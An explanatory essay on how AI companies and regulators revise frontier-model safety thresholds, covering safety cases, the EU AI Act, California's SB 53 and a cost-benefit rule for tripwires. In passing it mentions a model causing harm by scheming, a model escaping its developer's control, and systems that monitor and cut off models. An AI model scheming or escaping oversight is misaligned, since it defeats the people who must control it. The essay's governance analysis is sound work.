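In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again. Much of the text dated from 2023, and models were approaching or crossing its thresholds, The Free Press Journal reports. OpenAI said its stricter safety measures reflected its models' growing abilities and were not solely a response to the July break-in. It was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" and released it to a few vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. By early December it had apparently not published the new text.

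### Safety cases

OpenAI has meanwhile turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

A developer can argue that its model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists these as the usual options. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability and has to rely on its safeguards or on the model's alignment, which are both harder to test.

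Requiring a safety case also means that work can't begin until someone approves the argument, whereas a tripwire lets work continue until a measurement stops it. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, an OpenAI system that authorises research jobs and requires every job that runs AI agents to be linked to an approved safety case. It can also cut off a job's model within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards that likewise start well before release, with isolated environments during research and close monitoring of models in internal use. The High level had required nothing of this kind for the internal tests that led to the break-in.

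OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a reactor. Approving a safety case also gives little assurance if its argument is weak, and outside reviewers found weaknesses in Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Safety cases could also make revisions harder to follow, because a company could lower its standard of evidence in an internal safety case without leaving any public record, whereas anyone can compare two published versions of a framework.

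### Measurement, danger and cost

Some revisions follow from better measurement. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because its best tests kept changing. In such cases the company still worries about the same danger but thinks different evidence would reveal it.

Other revisions reflect a changed view of the danger. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet its criteria, and Anthropic decided that CB-2 should depend on whether a model could replace a scarce specialist. The break-in led OpenAI to put more safeguards around training and internal testing.

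Companies also change how much they are willing to give up. The clearest example is Anthropic dropping its pause pledge, since its executive cited competitors as the reason, not safer models. But the argument about competitors is partly about danger too. Pausing alone is a greater sacrifice because the company loses ground, and it may also prevent less harm because a rival could build the same system anyway. If competition is the reason for dropping the pledge, the company should restore it once rivals agree to pause as well.

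Developers can also become more willing to accept setbacks for safety. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and will wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough by then. No pledge required this delay, which came nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The delay may have reduced risk as much as a promised one would have, but outsiders have no basis for predicting whether there will be another.

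### Do thresholds move when models approach them?

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, partly because AI risk management is young. They also found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker standard.

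The timing of some changes looks suspicious. Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before first having to meet it, and reworded its CB-2 threshold two weeks before releasing a model that came close to it. OpenAI says it is rewriting its framework as its models approach or cross the old thresholds.

But timing alone is weak evidence. If a company released a major model every eight weeks and revised its policy on random dates, a quarter of the revisions would fall within the two weeks before a release. Staff also discover what is unclear about a definition when they try to apply it to a real model, which is an innocent reason to revise it at that point. In two prominent cases in the autumn of 2026, companies declared that they had met a threshold instead of redefining it to avoid crossing it. OpenAI declared Astra Critical while the framework was under revision, and Anthropic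 declared that it had met its twofold threshold.

A better test is whether the revision changes the verdict, which the company could check by applying both the old and the new definition to its next model and publishing both results. If the model crosses only the old threshold, the company should justify the new one with evidence it had before it tested the model. If Anthropic had done this for Claude Mythos 5, readers would know whether the new wording of CB-2 changed the verdict.

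Standards can also fall without any framework being revised. Stelling and colleagues point out that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released, which could weaken standards across the industry. For example, if companies accept a 10% increase in risk over the riskiest available model with each release, the accepted risk is 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

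OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* avoids this problem for biology by comparing a model's help with that of tools available in 2021. This baseline stays fixed, but the comparison gets harder to run each year because evaluators have to find people who can work without newer tools and keep them from using those tools.

### What the law requires

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act empowers the European Commission to update the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations as algorithms and hardware improve, and to add other indicators. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a change. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class, so it needn't amend the number for every exception.

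The EU's code of practice covers the thresholds companies set for themselves. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate, and must record how and why they made any changes. California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

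Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's own definitions, such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can change them. The Commission can therefore act faster than California, though California's process leaves more of the decision to elected legislators. Neither system requires a company to get approval before loosening its own threshold.

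Enforcement may even encourage companies to loosen their definitions. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. A company that keeps its promises vague is less likely to break them. It can also write one document for the regulator and keep another for its own decisions. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic for writing a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its scaling policy. OpenAI has a similar pair of frameworks.

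In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that federal law give the government more power. According to Diario TI, he prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute. A qualified agency, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set the thresholds and could revise them without waiting for Congress. The authorities could block a model that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't propose any values for the thresholds.

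He does suggest a length for one precaution, a required wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a much more capable model to help build its successors. The agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Some critics think the whole approach is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), wants a ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control.

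An earlier draft bill from Anthropic does set numerical thresholds. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Politico obtained the confidential text in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and could cost over $1 billion or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge.

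These numbers are thresholds for the size of the harm, not its probability. A 1% chance of $1 billion in damage and a 50% chance might both count as "foreseeable", though they would justify very different precautions.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple decision rule supplies the missing probability. If a precaution costs C and would avert a loss of L, and the harm has probability p, the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C. The developer should therefore act when

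p > C / L.

Suppose the precaution costs 1 unit and the harm it prevents would cost 50. The developer should then take the precaution when the probability of harm is above 2%. If a new model starts with a 0.5% chance of causing the harm, the odds are 1 to 199. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the odds to 9 to 199, a probability of 4.3%. This is above 2%, so the tripwire should stay as it is.

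Now suppose new evidence shows that the warning's likelihood ratio is only 2, much lower than people thought. The warning then raises the probability to just 1%, so the trigger needs a stronger signal. To reach 2%, the likelihood ratio must be at least (1/49) / (1/199), or about 4.1. The developer could look for a higher score that meets this standard, or add more tests. Two independent tests with a ratio of 2 each would fall just short, with a combined ratio of 4, but three would be enough.

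A ratio of 1 to 50 is plausible for a real precaution. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing it used. If the monitored work would otherwise need $10 billion of computing, the monitoring costs $2 billion. Karnofsky's tripwires used a catastrophe costing $100 billion. If the monitoring would prevent that whole loss, the threshold is again 2%.

Each kind of revision changes a different part of the calculation. Better measurement changes the likelihood ratio, a new view of the danger changes the starting probability or the loss, and a new willingness to accept C changes how heavily the company weighs it. A company that rewrites a tripwire could say which of these it changed, and by how much. For example, it might argue that a rival would probably cause the same harm anyway, so a pause would avert a loss of 20 instead of 50. That would raise the threshold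 for action to 5%, and critics could dispute the estimate of 20 because the company had stated it.

### How much depends on guesses

The inputs are hard to estimate, and modest changes to them can reverse the decision:

| Change to the example | Act above | Probability after the warning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4.3% | Act |
| Starting probability of 0.1% | 2% | 0.9% | Don't act |
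| Likelihood ratio of 3 | 2% | 1.5% | Don't act |
| Averted loss of 20 | 5% | 4.3% | Don't act |
| Precaution prevents only half the loss | 4% | 4.3% | Act, barely |
| Loss of 500 | 0.2% | 4.3% | Act even without the warning |

In the last case, the starting probability of 0.5% is already above the threshold for action, so the developer should take the precaution at once and doesn't need a tripwire.

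Real disagreements are much larger than the changes in the table. In the conditional trees study, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%, so the two groups would often make opposite decisions after the same warning. The biology survey is more useful here because its experts agreed more closely with the superforecasters. The median expert thought a top score on the virology test would raise the chance of a large epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Someone who accepts the 1.5% figure should favour any precaution that would avert a loss of at least 67 times its cost in such an epidemic.

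The answer also depends on whose losses count. A developer pays for its own precautions, but most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If the developer expects to bear a tenth of the loss of 50, it has a financial reason to act only above 20%, while the public would want it to act above 2%. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which would narrow the gap. Liability can't close the gap for the largest disasters, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

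This difference in incentives is the main reason not to leave revisions entirely to the developer, even if its staff are honest. When the evidence allows a threshold anywhere between 2% and 20%, a company can choose the convenient end without saying anything provably false.

### Safeguards against convenient revisions

Written reasons are the easiest safeguard to adopt, and both the EU code and California's law already require them. OpenAI says it records why it accepts a model's risk and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. When a company revises a threshold, its notice could record the same things about the change. The obvious objection is that a company can write a plausible reason for almost anything. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. Numbers would help, because if a company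 justifies a change by saying its test has a likelihood ratio of 2, later evidence can contradict that claim.

Outside review would add someone with less at stake in the result. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's first framework promised independent third-party audits of its test results. Anthropic promised that its board would approve changes to its policy. In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see unfinished models, source code and training data when an evaluation requires it. Their assignments cover alignment, monitoring and training, but apparently not changes to the thresholds.

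Reviewers still depend on the company for access and may not be allowed to publish what they find. Mowshowitz says developers have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, because they want to protect their intellectual property. If reviewers can't delay a change, they can only disagree with it afterwards. It would help if the company had to show the reviewer a proposed definition before testing the next model, so that neither knew which wording the model would pass.

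Safety margins allow for errors in the inputs. OpenAI says it uses them, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. In the example, a developer might act at 1% instead of 2%, which requires a likelihood ratio of only about 2. But separate margins multiply. If one analyst doubles the starting probability to be safe, another doubles the loss and a third doubles the likelihood ratio, the company will act on evidence about eight times weaker than it intended. It is better to make each estimate without a margin and apply one visible margin at the end.

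Fixing tests and pass marks in advance prevents a company from choosing the standard after it sees the score. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes such pass marks, though the final decision is still a "holistic judgment". Fixed tests can miss new risks, as Anthropic objected when it abandoned this approach. A company can meet most of this objection by setting the tests and pass marks before each new model and changing them only between rounds of testing.

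The strongest safeguard is to require more evidence to loosen a tripwire than to tighten it. Suppose the best estimate of a warning's likelihood ratio has fallen from 9 to 2, but the plausible range is 1 to 5. At 5, the warning would still imply a 2.5% chance of harm, so the developer should keep the tripwire until the top of the range falls below 4.1. The developer could add a new tripwire as soon as the top of its range exceeds 4.1. This is reasonable when a missed disaster is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary precaution.

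The drawback is that precautions would be easier to add than to remove. Evidence about rare disasters accumulates slowly, so the range may stay wide for years, and useless precautions could pile up because nobody can prove they are useless. A company that expects this may never promise a strict tripwire. It would be better to set a date for a specific study when the tripwire is introduced, such as a repeat of the novice biology trial with newer models, and to keep the precaution until the results are in. Giving each precaution an expiry date instead would prevent the buildup, but it would also let a necessary precaution lapse because nobody had studied it.
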